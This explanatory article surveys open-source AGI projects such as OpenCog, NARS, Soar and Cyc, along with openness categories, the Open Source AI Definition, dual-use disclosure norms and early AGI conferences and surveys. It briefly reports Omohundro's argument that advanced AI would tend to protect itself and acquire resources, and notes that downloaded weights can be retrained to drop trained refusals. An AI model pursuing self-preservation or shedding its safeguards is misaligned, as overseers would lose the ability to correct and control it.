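# Open-source artificial general intelligence projects and norms of disclosure

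## What is an open-source AGI project, and what can it disclose?

In an open-source artificial general intelligence (AGI) project, developers try to build AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains, and they publish the source code for anyone to read, use, change and share. A small group of researchers began such projects in the 2000s, when most of the field worked on narrower problems, and set up their own conferences. These projects started an argument about what developers of general AI systems should publish or withhold, which now concerns the largest AI companies.

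### Artificial general intelligence

The opposite of AGI is narrow AI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess but could do almost nothing else. "General" describes the range of a system's abilities, not their level, so a general system can still be fairly crude. AGI is therefore not strictly a synonym for human-level AI or for superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human ability), though people who use the term usually have a highly capable system in mind.

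An AGI project tries to build one system that can handle many kinds of problems, including some its developers did not foresee, whereas an ordinary AI project builds a system for one task, such as translation or reading X-rays. Many of the early AGI projects started from a cognitive architecture, a design for a whole mind that combines memory, reasoning, learning and goals. Others, including those at OpenAI and DeepMind, have relied mainly on training large neural networks.

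In 2020 Fitzgerald and colleagues counted 72 active AGI projects across 37 countries, about half of which published open-source code. The largest, which included DeepMind and OpenAI, had more than 100 times the staff of the smallest. The true number of projects was probably higher, because they relied on public information and searched mostly in English. They also left out many projects with a stated interest in AGI but little visible work on it.

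### What a developer can open

*Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, lists six things a developer can be open about: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. A developer can disclose some of these and withhold others, and can be more or less open about each. Bostrom noted that even the most open laboratories of the time could have gone further, for instance by putting always-on webcams and microphones in their offices. A current list should also include trained weights, the numbers that a neural network acquires in training and that determine its behaviour.

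With source code, a recipient can run a program, look for errors in it and change it. Scientific ideas take more work to use. Krakovna (2016) pointed out in *Clopen AI* that readers often struggle to reproduce a neural network's results from the paper alone, because training settings need careful tuning and computers differ. Data lets outsiders train their own systems and check what an existing system learned from. With the weights, they can run a model without training it from scratch, and adjust it with further training on their own examples.

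A statement about capabilities describes what a system can do now and what its developers expect next. Nobody can build a system from such a statement, but governments and rival firms can plan around it. Safety techniques are methods for keeping a system under control, which other developers can adopt and outside experts can test. Bostrom thought openness about these techniques was plainly good as long as it did not reveal too much else. His main worry about sharing code and science was that it could make a race between developers closer. If a project publishes its goals and how it governs itself, outsiders can judge whether they want it to succeed.

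These categories overlap, and a developer can be quite selective about what to release. Krakovna suggested publishing the code for a system's objective function, which specifies the system's goal, while withholding the code that does the optimising. The public could then check the goal.

Outsiders keep their copies of whichever of these a developer publishes. The developer can take down a download page or change the licence on the next version, but existing copies will still work. It can reliably end access only to a system that never leaves its own machines. Some disclosures lose their value over time, such as a forecast whose date has passed, but weights will run as well in five years as on the day of release, even if better models are available by then.

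### Code that people write and weights that they train

For ordinary software, "open source" has a fairly settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit organisation that maintains the standard definition, requires developers to supply source code in the form a programmer would prefer to modify. Its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* on AI use the Linux kernel as the model case. People wrote the kernel's source code, and anyone can read it, change it and rebuild the running program from it.

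A hand-built cognitive architecture fits this pattern well. Its developers write the rules of inference, the memory structures and the procedure that selects the next goal. Anyone who downloads the code can trace a decision back to the lines that produced it, change those lines and run the altered program. The fit is imperfect because an architecture that learns also accumulates knowledge in data files as it runs. But the code is most of the system, so a project that publishes its code discloses nearly everything.

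Developers write the program that trains a neural network, and the training sets the network's weights, often billions of them. Researchers can recover some of the structure in these weights by experiment, but nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code. Open-source developers therefore disagree about which part of such a system is the "source".

One participant in *Proposal to handle Data Openness in the Open Source AI definition*, a thread on the Initiative's forum, argued that a model's source is its training data together with its code. If every working copy of PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, vanished, anyone with the source could compile a new one within the hour. If the weights of Llama, Meta's family of models, were lost, nobody outside Meta could rebuild them, because outsiders have neither the data nor the code. On this view, weights are like a compiled program,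 which a company can give away without making it open source.

The Initiative replies that training data is not source code. An article from All Things Open, an open-source conference, also argues that source code gives explicit instructions, whereas data shapes a model through patterns. Even the original developers find it hard to repeat a training run exactly. People who want to change a trained model can start from its weights and train it a little further, so they do not necessarily go back to the raw data.

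The PostgreSQL comparison seems decisive against calling weights alone open source. It is a weaker objection to a rule that developers publish the weights, all the code and a thorough account of the data, because a well-funded outsider could then build something close to the original. The objection still has some force, because if a model was trained on confidential hospital records, no description of those records would let an outsider recreate the same model.

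### The Open Source Initiative's definition

The Open Source Initiative adopted a rule of that kind in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024. The definition requires that users be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, study how it works, modify it and share it. So that users can exercise those freedoms, the developer must release the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and information about the training data detailed enough that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system".

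The requirements for data depend on its legal status. Developers must say where others can find public data or buy data that is for sale. They may withhold data that they cannot lawfully share, such as patient records, but must describe it in enough detail that a hospital could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. The Initiative's texts are somewhat unclear on whether developers must release data that they can freely share. The frequently asked questions require them to, but the definition itself mentions only information about data. According to Clubic's *Open source ou open weights* (2026), a French trade-press article, the definition creates no duty to publish any dataset.

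The exemption for unshareable data drew most of the criticism. Some open-source advocates hold that without all the data, nobody can fully reproduce a system or check its security. The Initiative answered that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche and shut it out of fields such as medicine. Brockmeier (2024), in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open*, reported that the Initiative's board spent much of a public question session the day after the announcement on concerns about the definition. In autumn 2026 the Initiative began its *Open Source AI Salons*, a series of meetings on the definition's future, but its site still listed version 1.0 when it posted the conference report *ATO 2026* that December.

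Most models that companies advertise as open meet a lower standard called open weights, which means that the developer offers the trained parameters for download, often without the training data or training code. The term is less firmly defined than open-source software, and the licence may add limits. Tech.eu's *Open AI closes the gap as Europe bets on sovereignty and infrastructure* (2026) reports that the licence for Mistral Medium 3.5 has a clause tied to the user's revenue. When volunteers tested existing models against the Initiative's definition, Pythia, OLMo and T5 were among those that passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral failed because of missing components or restrictive terms. Tech.eu also reports that Mozilla examined 16 notable releases in 2026 and found none with the full account of training data that the definition requires.

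The missing parts matter most to people who want to study a model. The Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) describes an experiment on OLMo, a language model from the research institute Ai2. Researchers inserted new facts into the training data and watched the model memorise or forget them during training. They needed the dataset and copies of the model saved at different stages of training, which a download of the final weights doesn't include. The Initiative treats safety as a separate subject, so a dangerous model could fully meet its definition. Legislators have also written their own tests for open models, which may not match the Initiative's definition.

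### One system, four releases

Imagine a system called Tern that can learn most kinds of office work from written instructions. It consists of a large neural network, which cost $50 million to train, and a hand-written program that manages its memory and plans. Its developers are deciding how to release it.

They could publish a paper. Other laboratories would learn that the approach works, which is useful in itself, and roughly how it works. To build their own Tern, they would have to write the code, collect the data, find the right settings and pay for the training. Only a few organisations could do this, and it might take them a year.

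If the developers publish the code instead, recipients don't have to write it themselves. A programmer can read the planning module, find and fix a bug in it, or reuse it in another project. But the network in the download is untrained and can do nothing until the recipient spends the $50 million to train it. If Tern were a hand-built architecture with no network, the download would contain the whole system.

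Releasing the weights, with the short program needed to run them, removes that cost. Anyone with suitable hardware can have Tern working the same afternoon and can run it offline, on private documents, without paying or telling the developers. They can also retrain it for new purposes, including to comply with requests the developers had trained it to refuse. If the developers later find a serious fault, they can publish a better version, but the faulty one remains in circulation.

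The last option is to keep Tern on the developers' own servers and let customers send it requests over the internet. Customers can then use the trained system without receiving any of its parts. The developers can screen requests, close an account, repair a fault for everyone at once or shut the service down. Mozilla's *A New Approach to Open Source AI* presents a framework in which a model's risk depends on such safeguards as well as on the weights, and anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developers' safeguards. But customers of the hosted service have to trust a system that they cannot inspect, on terms that the developers can change. The developers also cannot take back answers already sent, and a competitor could use a large collection of them to train an imitation.

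### Disclosure norms and dual use

A disclosure norm is a shared expectation, written or unwritten, of what a developer publishes, to whom and when. Academic science has a strong norm of publishing, and AI research adopted much of it. Bostrom observed that AI researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because papers build their reputations, so companies had a self-interested reason to be open. Krakovna wanted the leading companies to agree on joint guidelines for what to share, partly because outsiders can hardly verify how much a company discloses, let alone enforce complete openness or complete secrecy.

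The argument for withholding anything is that knowledge and technology can be dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who break in. The more general a system is, the harder it is to publish only its beneficial uses. Bostrom thought that a developer could sensibly withhold the code for an autonomous weapon, but that basic AI research offers few cases this easy because it seeks methods that work on almost any problem.

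Other fields faced this problem earlier. In computer security, many researchers practise coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which they report a flaw privately to the software's maker, allow time for a repair and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for such flaws, normally allows 90 days. Biologists have turned to review before publication. In 2011, after two research groups had made H5N1 bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, a US government advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out details of the methods. The board changed its position after seeing revised manuscripts, and both papers appeared in 2012. That year the US government also introduced a policy for reviewing the risks of such experiments when it funds them.

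Neither practice transfers easily to AI. A security researcher can publish a flaw after 90 days because most users should be able to install a fix by then, but a downloaded copy of a model's weights stays unfixed unless the person who has it chooses to install the fix. The reviewers of the flu papers could point to the passages that worried them, whereas a model's weights are a file of several billion numbers with no passages to remove, so reviewers would have to judge the model by testing what it does.

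## Who started the early open-source AGI projects, and what did they build?

The best-known early project is OpenCog, a cognitive architecture that American mathematician and AI researcher Ben Goertzel and several colleagues began to publish in 2008. They hoped students, volunteers and donors would help them develop it to human-level intelligence. It never reached that level, and they have since rewritten most of it. Other researchers open-sourced their own systems, some to let people test a theory of intelligence and some to find customers.

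### From Webmind to OpenCog

Goertzel came to AI through mathematics and philosophy. In an early book, *The Structure of Intelligence*, he defined general intelligence as the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments. In the early 1990s he wrote programs that were supposed to organise themselves by finding patterns. They had no practical use, and he could not tell whether the approach was wrong or the programs were too small. At Webmind, a late-1990s start-up, his team tried to run such programs at a much larger scale across the internet. He considered the computers and networks of the time inadequate. The company closed in 2001.

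Goertzel and several colleagues then founded Novamente LLC and built the Novamente Cognition Engine. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) describes the main change from Webmind, which worked through many small agents in turn and was supposed to produce thinking from their combined activity. Novamente kept all its knowledge in one shared memory and worked through a handful of processes, such as reasoning and learning, that read and changed it. This suited ordinary computers, which keep memory and processor apart. Webmind's design would have run best on a machine with many thousands of independent processors.

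Novamente LLC kept its engine's code private and worked on characters for online games and virtual worlds. In 2008 it released large parts of the engine, but not all of it, as OpenCog. UMBC ebiquity's *Ben Goertzel*, a biography from about that time, credits him with both the open-source framework and a proprietary engine. The developers first announced OpenCog under the GNU General Public License, which requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its code. They later settled on the Affero version, which extends that requirement to anyone who runs a modified version as an online service.

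Novamente shared the cost with the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI), a small American non-profit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). SIAI's funding began in January 2008, according to *The Open Cognition Project*, OpenCog's home page in early 2009. That summer Google paid eleven students to write code for OpenCog through Summer of Code, its program for bringing students into open-source software, and supported the project again in 2009. David Hart and Goertzel presented the framework at a workshop of AGI-08, the first conference on AGI. In October 2008, 30 people attended a developers' meeting in California.

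SIAI later stopped supporting OpenCog. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, wrote that the relationship shrank after Michael Vassar replaced Tyler Emerson as the institute's head, and that SIAI then decided OpenCog was outside its focus. Goertzel had held the title of Director of Research there, but the only research he directed was OpenCog, so he gave up the title and stayed on as an adviser. The Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety researchers, also records the joint funding in 2008, but the explanation for why it ended comes from Goertzel. He and the institute's researchers also disagreed openly about whether anyone could safely build AGI without first proving it harmless.

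### How OpenCog was meant to work

OpenCog was a set of tools that other researchers could use for their own designs. Goertzel wanted to use these tools to build CogPrime, his design for a complete mind.

OpenCog is built around the AtomSpace, a shared memory made of nodes and links, both of which the developers call Atoms. A node might stand for "ball" and a link for "balls are toys". Unlike links in an ordinary network, these can join more than two nodes. They can also point to other links, so the memory can hold a statement about a statement, such as "Anna thinks that the ball is under the bed". An Atom can carry a truth value, which has one number for how often a statement holds and another for how much evidence supports it. It can also carry an attention value, which records how important the Atom currently is.

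Three processes do much of the work on this memory:

- Probabilistic Logic Networks (PLN) draws conclusions from uncertain statements.
- MOSES, an evolutionary method, searches for short programs that fit past experience.
- ECAN, the attention system, decides which Atoms the other processes should work on.

Suppose a household robot runs this system. There is a closed box of toys, and someone asks the robot to fetch one that rolls. Language software turns the request into Atoms, and the robot adopts it as a goal. The AtomSpace already records, from experience, that 80% of the toys in the box are balls and that 90% of balls roll. As background, it also records that 20% of all the objects the robot knows are balls and 30% roll.

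The memory may contain millions of other Atoms, and a reasoner that tried every combination would never finish. ECAN narrows the search by treating attention as a currency. The request gives some attention to the Atoms for "toy" and "roll", which pass a share along their links to "ball". ECAN also deducts attention from Atoms as "rent", so unused Atoms run out and the reasoner stops considering them.

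PLN can now combine the two statements. Call the toys in the box A, balls B and things that roll C, and write s for the proportion in each statement. The deduction rule is:

s(AC) = s(AB) × s(BC) + (1 − s(AB)) × (s(C) − s(B) × s(BC)) / (1 − s(B))

The first part covers the toys that are balls and comes to 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. The second part covers the 20% that are not balls. Out of 100 known objects, 30 roll and 18 of those are balls, which leaves 12 rolling objects among the 80 that are not balls, or 15%. The second part is therefore 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03. Adding the two parts, PLN estimates that 75% of the toys in the box roll. This assumes that the balls in the box roll as often as other balls, so the estimate would be wrong if the box held only flat ones.

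The robot opens the box and finds that a child has taken all the balls. PLN has only one estimate, 15%, for everything else, which doesn't help the robot choose. MOSES can use the robot's records of toys it has pushed. It starts with a very simple program, makes many variants, scores each on how well it predicts which toys rolled, and produces new variants from the best ones. It might produce the rule "the toy is round or has wheels". The system stores this rule as Atoms, PLN applies it to a toy car, and the robot picks up the car.

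Goertzel calls this kind of cooperation cognitive synergy. When one process gets stuck, the system hands the problem to another that works with a different kind of knowledge. His case for CogPrime depends on it. *CogPrime* (Goertzel, 2012) argued that a completed system would reach human-level intelligence after a modest amount of experience in a body that let it explore a reasonably rich world. Goertzel described the argument as qualitative, and it was also hard to test on a partial system. In 2010 he estimated that his teams had implemented about 40% of the design and warned that 40% of a brain does not give 40% of its abilities. That may well be true, but it meant that a disappointing prototype was weak evidence against the design, and a sceptical donor had little except Goertzel's judgement to rely on.

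### Money, robots and a token sale

In 2010 Goertzel estimated the cost of the remaining work. He wanted 33 people, fewer than the 45 who had worked on AGI at Webmind. At an average of $130,000 each, plus hardware and an office, they would cost about $5 million a year. He estimated that $25 million over five years would produce an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly the understanding of a small child that researchers could then teach and study. He thought he could cut the total to $10 million by moving the work abroad and hiring more local staff.

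Nobody gave Goertzel that sum. He wrote that he had spoken to wealthy people who liked the project but wanted more confidence that it would succeed. He hoped for a demonstration that would do for AGI what Sputnik had done for space flight, but admitted he needed the money to build it. In the meantime, Novamente's paying projects supported some of the work, and the developers had chosen which 40% to build largely according to what clients needed. Graduate students at Xiamen University in China also used OpenCog to control robots.

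Later support came from the Hong Kong government, Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the foundation of Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. The foundation had already given Goertzel a $100,000 grant in 2001. Hanson Robotics, a Hong Kong company that makes humanoid robots, was also a backer. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (Goertzel, 2021) lists him as the company's chief scientist from 2014 to 2019 and then its chief science adviser until 2020.

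The company's most famous robot, Sophia, brought OpenCog more publicity than any other use of it. By 2018 Sophia's software included OpenCog alongside scripted speech and a chat program. Hanson went much further in public, once saying that Sophia was "basically alive". Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, dismissed the whole project in coarse terms, and Goertzel conceded in an interview that Sophia did not have human-like general intelligence. Television viewers could not tell which of Sophia's answers were scripted, so her appearances are poor evidence of what OpenCog could do.

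In 2017 Goertzel co-founded SingularityNET to run a marketplace where AI programs could buy services from one another, with payments recorded on a blockchain (a shared ledger that no single company controls). That December it sold about $36 million of its digital tokens. This was more than the $25 million he had asked for in 2010, but SingularityNET also had to build the marketplace, so it did not spend all of the money on CogPrime.

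### What OpenCog achieved

The software worked in limited settings. Goertzel's team used the Novamente engine to control virtual dogs that learned simple tricks from a human player's example. Researchers used MOSES to find patterns in genetic data. Later developers built chatbots that could take in camera images and direct a robot's movements, and an agent that learned and reasoned in the game *Minecraft*. None of these systems could do nearly as many kinds of things as a small child can.

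OpenCog's roadmap once included the milestone "2019-2021: Full-On Human Level AGI". As of 2021, the developers described what was left in the project's main code repository as obsolete. They had moved the best parts elsewhere, and some of the rest would not compile. They called the repository "very far from" AGI and compared it to a laboratory full of equipment in varying states of repair. Projects rarely describe their own work this bluntly, and outsiders can check the description because the code is public.

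A reviewer for the website Reducing Suffering had doubted OpenCog's timetable much earlier, calling it "absurdly optimistic". The reviewer, who had looked at the project only briefly, still thought it one of the more impressive AGI efforts because its programmers were building robust software instead of just enough code for a paper. Goertzel was more cautious in his academic work. His 2014 paper with Yu, *From here to AGI*, described the complex architectures in the field as "partially implemented and inadequately tested".

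Press coverage in 2017 reported that more than 50 companies, including Huawei and Cisco, were using OpenCog. Even if this is accurate, it is little evidence of work on AGI, because a company can use only the AtomSpace as a database or only MOSES as a data-analysis tool.

Goertzel blames the slow progress on a lack of money, and this explanation has some merit. He never had the full-time team he asked for, so nobody has tested a complete CogPrime. But OpenCog was also hard to use and did not scale well. When two developers, Alexey Potapov and Vitaly Bogdanov, connected it to Torch, a library for neural networks, it could not keep up with Torch, especially on graphics processors. More programmers could perhaps have fixed these problems. It is much less certain that the repaired system would have become a general intelligence, because that depends on the untested claim that its parts would work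 together.

Publishing the code brought in useful work. Linas Vepstas wrote a pattern matcher, which finds every part of the AtomSpace that fits a given description. Goertzel and colleagues count it among the most significant contributions after the release, and it grew into a small programming system. Vepstas has continued to develop the AtomSpace separately from Goertzel's newer project.

### Hyperon and SingularityNET today

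The newer project, OpenCog Hyperon, is a redesign almost from scratch, but it keeps the AtomSpace and the general approach. Its main addition is a programming language called MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the AtomSpace.

A small MeTTa program shows how this works. The first three lines store three facts in memory: Sam is a frog, Tom is a cat and Sophia is a robot. The fourth line searches for anything that fits the pattern "$x is a robot", where $x can stand for any name, and puts the result into the sentence "I know $x the robot". MeTTa returns "I know Sophia the robot". An ordinary database could also answer this query, but MeTTa stores the query in the same form as the facts, so another program can find it, reason about it and rewrite it. The developers want Hyperon to examine and improve its own methods in this way. Potapov argues that a library written in Python could not support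 this, because the system could not inspect the Python code as part of its knowledge.

Goertzel had long advised AGI researchers against inventing programming languages. He had seen people invent one to make their work easier, then find 30 years later that they had spent their careers on it. He thinks Hyperon is different because his team had already built many prototypes and knew what they needed. His argument is reasonable, but the warning still seems sound.

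The developers publish Hyperon's core code under the MIT licence, which lets companies use and change it without publishing their own versions. *What exactly is the Hyperon AGI Framework Alpha 1?*, a community forum entry by the project's representatives, describes Alpha 1 as the project's first public release, with a fast AtomSpace and the MeTTa language. The representatives present it as a basis for building general intelligence rather than a finished one. On another forum, the developers describe their MeTTa interpreter as a place for experiments and prototypes. They are also developing a distributed AtomSpace, which can store very large collections of knowledge in external databases.

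SingularityNET remains the project's main institutional home. In 2024 it joined Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol, two other blockchain ventures, in the Artificial Superintelligence Alliance, whose members agreed to merge their tokens. Ocean Protocol withdrew in October 2025. Goertzel still runs SingularityNET. At the AGI conference in Reykjavik in August 2025, his *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, 2025) presented the framework as a practical path to both AGI and superintelligence.

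He and his colleagues do not expect large language models, the neural networks behind most current AI products, to reach human-level general intelligence alone. They designed Hyperon to work with these models and supply the reasoning and memory they think the models lack. The prototypes so far can show only that the software runs. To show that Hyperon adds much to a modern language model, somebody would have to compare the combined system with the model alone on tasks that the Hyperon team did not choose.

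### Why other projects opened their code

Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University who worked with Goertzel at Novamente, defines intelligence as the ability to adapt while short of both knowledge and time. His Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System (NARS) therefore treats every belief as open to revision. It records each statement's frequency, meaning how often it has held, and a confidence based on the amount of evidence. With w observations, the confidence is w / (w + 1) in the usual setting. If three of four observed swans were white, NARS gives "swans are white" a frequency of 0.75 and a confidence of 0.8. Confidence approaches 1 as evidence accumulates but never reaches it.

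For the toy box, NARS would multiply the two frequencies, 0.8 and 0.9, and conclude 0.72, whereas PLN arrived at 0.75. The difference comes from the background figures, which NARS leaves out because Wang does not assume that a system has reliable statistics about the world. OpenNARS, the public version, contains working code for his logic and the program that controls it. Its developers first released it under the GNU General Public License and later under the MIT licence. Other researchers can use the code to test Wang's theory on problems he did not pick.

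John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom created Soar at Carnegie Mellon University in the early 1980s to find a single set of mechanisms that could account for all kinds of thinking. Soar runs on if-then rules. When the rules do not settle what to do next, the program treats that choice as a smaller problem, solves it and saves the solution as a new rule for later use. Laird's group at the University of Michigan publishes the whole architecture under a BSD licence, which allows almost any use, so laboratories can run experiments on the same program and compare results.

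Soar began with a scientific aim, but it has also controlled simulated aircraft in US military training. Military ties are fairly typical of the academic projects. In their survey, Fitzgerald and colleagues found that many of the academic projects with stated intellectual goals had money from military research agencies such as DARPA.

Stan Franklin's group at the University of Memphis built LIDA, a model of the mind based on the theory that many unconscious processes compete for a place in consciousness. The group shared LIDA's software framework, including the source code, under a licence that prohibited commercial use. That restriction meant it was not open source by the Open Source Initiative's standards, but the licence gave most university researchers the access they needed.

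Cycorp, a company in Texas, released part of its Cyc system for business reasons. Douglas Lenat had started Cyc in 1984 to give computers common sense by having people write down millions of everyday facts and rules, such as the rule that a person cannot be in two places at once. The full system took decades of paid work, and Cycorp sold access to it. In 2002 the company released OpenCyc, a free sample with about 6,000 concepts and 60,000 facts, under the Apache licence, which permits commercial use. By 2012 OpenCyc had grown to about 239,000 concepts and two million facts. But Cycorp withheld much of the knowledge that made Cyc useful, and supplied the reasoning engine as a compiled program without source code.

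OpenCyc let people try Cycorp's approach and build on its vocabulary. Cycorp withdrew it in 2017, partly because users were mistaking this sample for the full Cyc product. Copies still circulate, but Cycorp no longer updates them.

Numenta, a California company that Jeff Hawkins co-founded in 2005, wants to work out how the human neocortex learns and build machines on the same principles. In 2013 it released NuPIC as open source. NuPIC learns patterns in a stream of data and flags events that do not fit, such as a server fault. Numenta released the code under the GNU General Public License, later the Affero version, and sold separate licences to companies that did not want to share their own code. This attracted outside researchers while still allowing commercial sales. NuPIC was mainly used to detect anomalies, which falls far short of general intelligence. In 2024 Numenta began a new open-source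 effort, the Thousand Brains Project, under the MIT licence.

The game developer Marek Rosa founded GoodAI in Prague in 2014. The company released some software and published its research plans. GoodAI's *Roadmap* describes a 2017 version that listed, in order, the skills an AI would need to acquire on the way to human-level intelligence. The 2021/22 version replaces the ordered list with four research areas, including learning to learn and lifelong learning, and explains how outside researchers with GoodAI grants would contribute.

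## What did the AGI conferences do, and how open was the field?

The AGI conferences brought together researchers who had been working on separate designs for a general intelligence, and the organisers of the first one put nearly all its talks online. Safety and disclosure got much less time than the designs. By 2020 almost half of the known AGI projects had published at least some code, about the same share as in 2017.

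### From Bethesda to Memphis

In May 2006 Ben Goertzel helped organise a small workshop on AGI in Bethesda, Maryland. He and Pei Wang edited a book of papers from it, which IOS Press published the next year. A larger and more formal meeting, the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence (AGI-08), ran from 1 to 3 March 2008 at the University of Memphis. Stan Franklin, who led the LIDA project there, chaired it, and his co-chairs included Goertzel, Wang and the futurist and entrepreneur Bruce Klein. The organisers held it in cooperation with AAAI, the main American scholarly society for AI, so it had at least some recognition from the AI establishment.

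In *Announcement*, Goertzel (2007) hoped the conference would turn AGI into a coherent field of research. He and the other organisers argued in the call for papers that AI had begun as an attempt to build thinking machines and had retreated to narrow tasks when this proved very difficult. They wrote that more and more researchers now thought a return to the original goal was necessary and feasible. The organisers accepted any technique but particularly wanted projects with a theory of intelligence as a whole, an engineering plan based on it and some concrete results. The cognitive architectures of the time fitted that description well. The programme committee of 40 included Douglas Lenat of Cycorp and researchers from IBM, Intel and Los Alamos National Laboratory.

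Anyone could attend, whether or not they worked at a university. IOS Press printed the proceedings, and the organisers promised free online access to every accepted paper. They also posted videos of 29 of the 31 talks in the main sessions, many with slides and some with transcripts, so people who did not go to Memphis could follow most of the meeting. In Bostrom's terms, this was openness about science. The call for papers set no conditions about source code, so each project could decide whether to publish its own.

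### Ethics and the later conferences

Judging by their titles, only one of the 31 talks in the main sessions was about ethics. In it, the roboticist Ronald Arkin described how to build ethical limits into the control system of a robot that can kill. The other talks covered reasoning, learning, language, models of the brain and similar topics. Titles are a crude measure, since a speaker can briefly discuss safety in a technical talk, but they give a fair idea of the priorities.

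The organisers held a workshop on the wider questions after the conference. They thought that people who debated the social effects of AGI often knew too little about the technical work, and they wanted the discussion to start from the research just presented. The AGI-08 workshop had ten talks. Hugo de Garis's "The Artilect War" discussed a future conflict over whether to build machines far more intelligent than people. Steve Omohundro's "The Basic AI Drives" argued that advanced AI systems with very different goals would tend to protect themselves and acquire resources. Two talks dealt directly with openness. Hart and Goertzel spoke about OpenCog, and the computer scientist Bill Hibbard argued for open-source AI.

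Several of the workshop's speakers, including de Garis, Hibbard and Goertzel, had also given technical talks at the AGI-08 conference, so some of the people discussing the dangers were also building the systems. This overlap was unusual in AI at the time. But a researcher who attended only the main programme could have heard no argument about whether to publish AGI code.

The organisers had also planned to discuss setting up a permanent body. The field now has an AGI Society, an annual conference and the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which is free to read. The conference proceedings became less open in 2011, when they moved to the publisher Springer, because Springer sells them. Many authors also post their papers online, though. In 2012 the conference met in Oxford alongside a separate meeting on the impacts and risks of AGI, so the two subjects were again close together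 but on different programmes. The Reykjavik meeting of August 2025 was the eighteenth in the series.

Some AGI researchers did write about safety in these years. Wang considered how NARS could manage its own motives to pursue its goals reliably. Kristinn Thórisson's group at Reykjavik University, which was building a system called AERA, argued that the right design principles would make it easy to keep an AGI safe as it improved itself. Fitzgerald and colleagues associate Goertzel and others with the broader view that developers can train an AGI to have safe goals, and that this takes care but not an unusual amount. Researchers who held that view had little reason to withhold their code.

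### What 21 attendees expected

At the second conference, AGI-09, held in the Washington area in March 2009, Ben Goertzel, the catastrophic-risk researcher Seth Baum and the sociologist Ted Goertzel asked attendees whether it mattered who built the first AGI. The magazine article *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) summarised the results, and *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) reported them in full.

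The survey had 21 respondents. Eleven were academics, including six doctoral students. Most of the others worked for independent research organisations, information technology organisations or large corporations, and one was a software patent attorney. All but four were doing AI research. Baum notes in *Artificial General Intelligence Research Page* that the team adapted the questionnaire from earlier studies of expert opinion. It combined standard questions with follow-up questions for each person. When predicting dates, respondents gave a best estimate and the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 25%, 75% and 90% chance of happening.

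The main milestone was the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, the median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would pass by 2020, 50% by 2040 and 90% by 2075. Respondents changed their predictions by only a few years when asked to suppose that AGI research received $100 billion a year, though because of a typo some of them read $1 billion. Many thought that progress depended on theoretical breakthroughs by a few capable people, and several preferred modest grants to many groups over one huge project. They had no obvious reason to understate the value of funding they might have received. Their answers are in some tension with Goertzel's view that a lack of money had held OpenCog back, although the $25 million he wanted was far closer to a modest grant than to $100 billion a year.

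The researchers then asked respondents to suppose that the first AGI able to pass the Turing test came from an open-source project, the US military or a private company seeking a profit, and to estimate the probability of a bad outcome for humanity in each case. Their estimates varied widely, and four respondents put the probability above 60% in all three cases. Only four gave the same figure for all three, so most of the others evidently thought it mattered who developed the AGI. They disagreed about which developer was safest, and Fitzgerald and colleagues note that they differed most over open-source projects and the military.

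The answers were so far apart that an average for each developer would describe almost nobody's opinion. Some respondents also feared the AGI itself, while others feared the people who would control it. Publishing the code might increase the first danger and reduce the second. If many people have an AGI, more people can make a mistake with it, but no single government or company can monopolise it. A single probability of a bad outcome combines both dangers, so we cannot tell from the survey which effect a respondent had in mind.

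Even among people committed enough to attend an AGI conference, there was no consensus. Some expected disaster whoever developed AGI first, and others thought the outcome depended on the developer. The sample is too small to show how common either opinion was. Four out of 21 is 19%, but even if the 21 had been a random sample of AGI researchers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 5% to 42%.

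AI Impacts points out that people who attend AGI conferences are probably much more optimistic than other experts about how soon human-level AI will arrive. In a 2006 poll of academic AI researchers, most of whom did not work on AGI, 41% said computers would never simulate every aspect of human intelligence and another 41% said it would take more than 50 years. The philosopher Anders Sandberg, posting as Anders3 (2011), made a similar point about a small survey of his own. He thought it proved nothing in particular, and that it agreed with earlier surveys, including the one at AGI-09, because the people who answer such questions tend to think alike. The disagreement over open-source development is therefore somewhat more notable, since it arose within a group that shared many other assumptions.

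### Counting the projects

Baum later surveyed the projects themselves. He published the first survey in 2017 for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank he had co-founded, and Fitzgerald and colleagues repeated it in 2020. Both surveys drew on the AGI conference proceedings, the AGI journal, earlier reviews and web searches. The second also drew on Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a website where programmers publish code. A project counted as active in 2020 if it had made any visible update since the start of 2018.

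They categorized each project based on what it had published. They classed a project as open if anyone could download some source code related to its work on AGI, restricted if it supplied such code only on request, and closed if it did neither. Releasing one program was therefore enough to make a project open. Intelligent Artifacts, an American company, counted as open because it had put some code on GitHub, although people needed an account to use its AGI platform.

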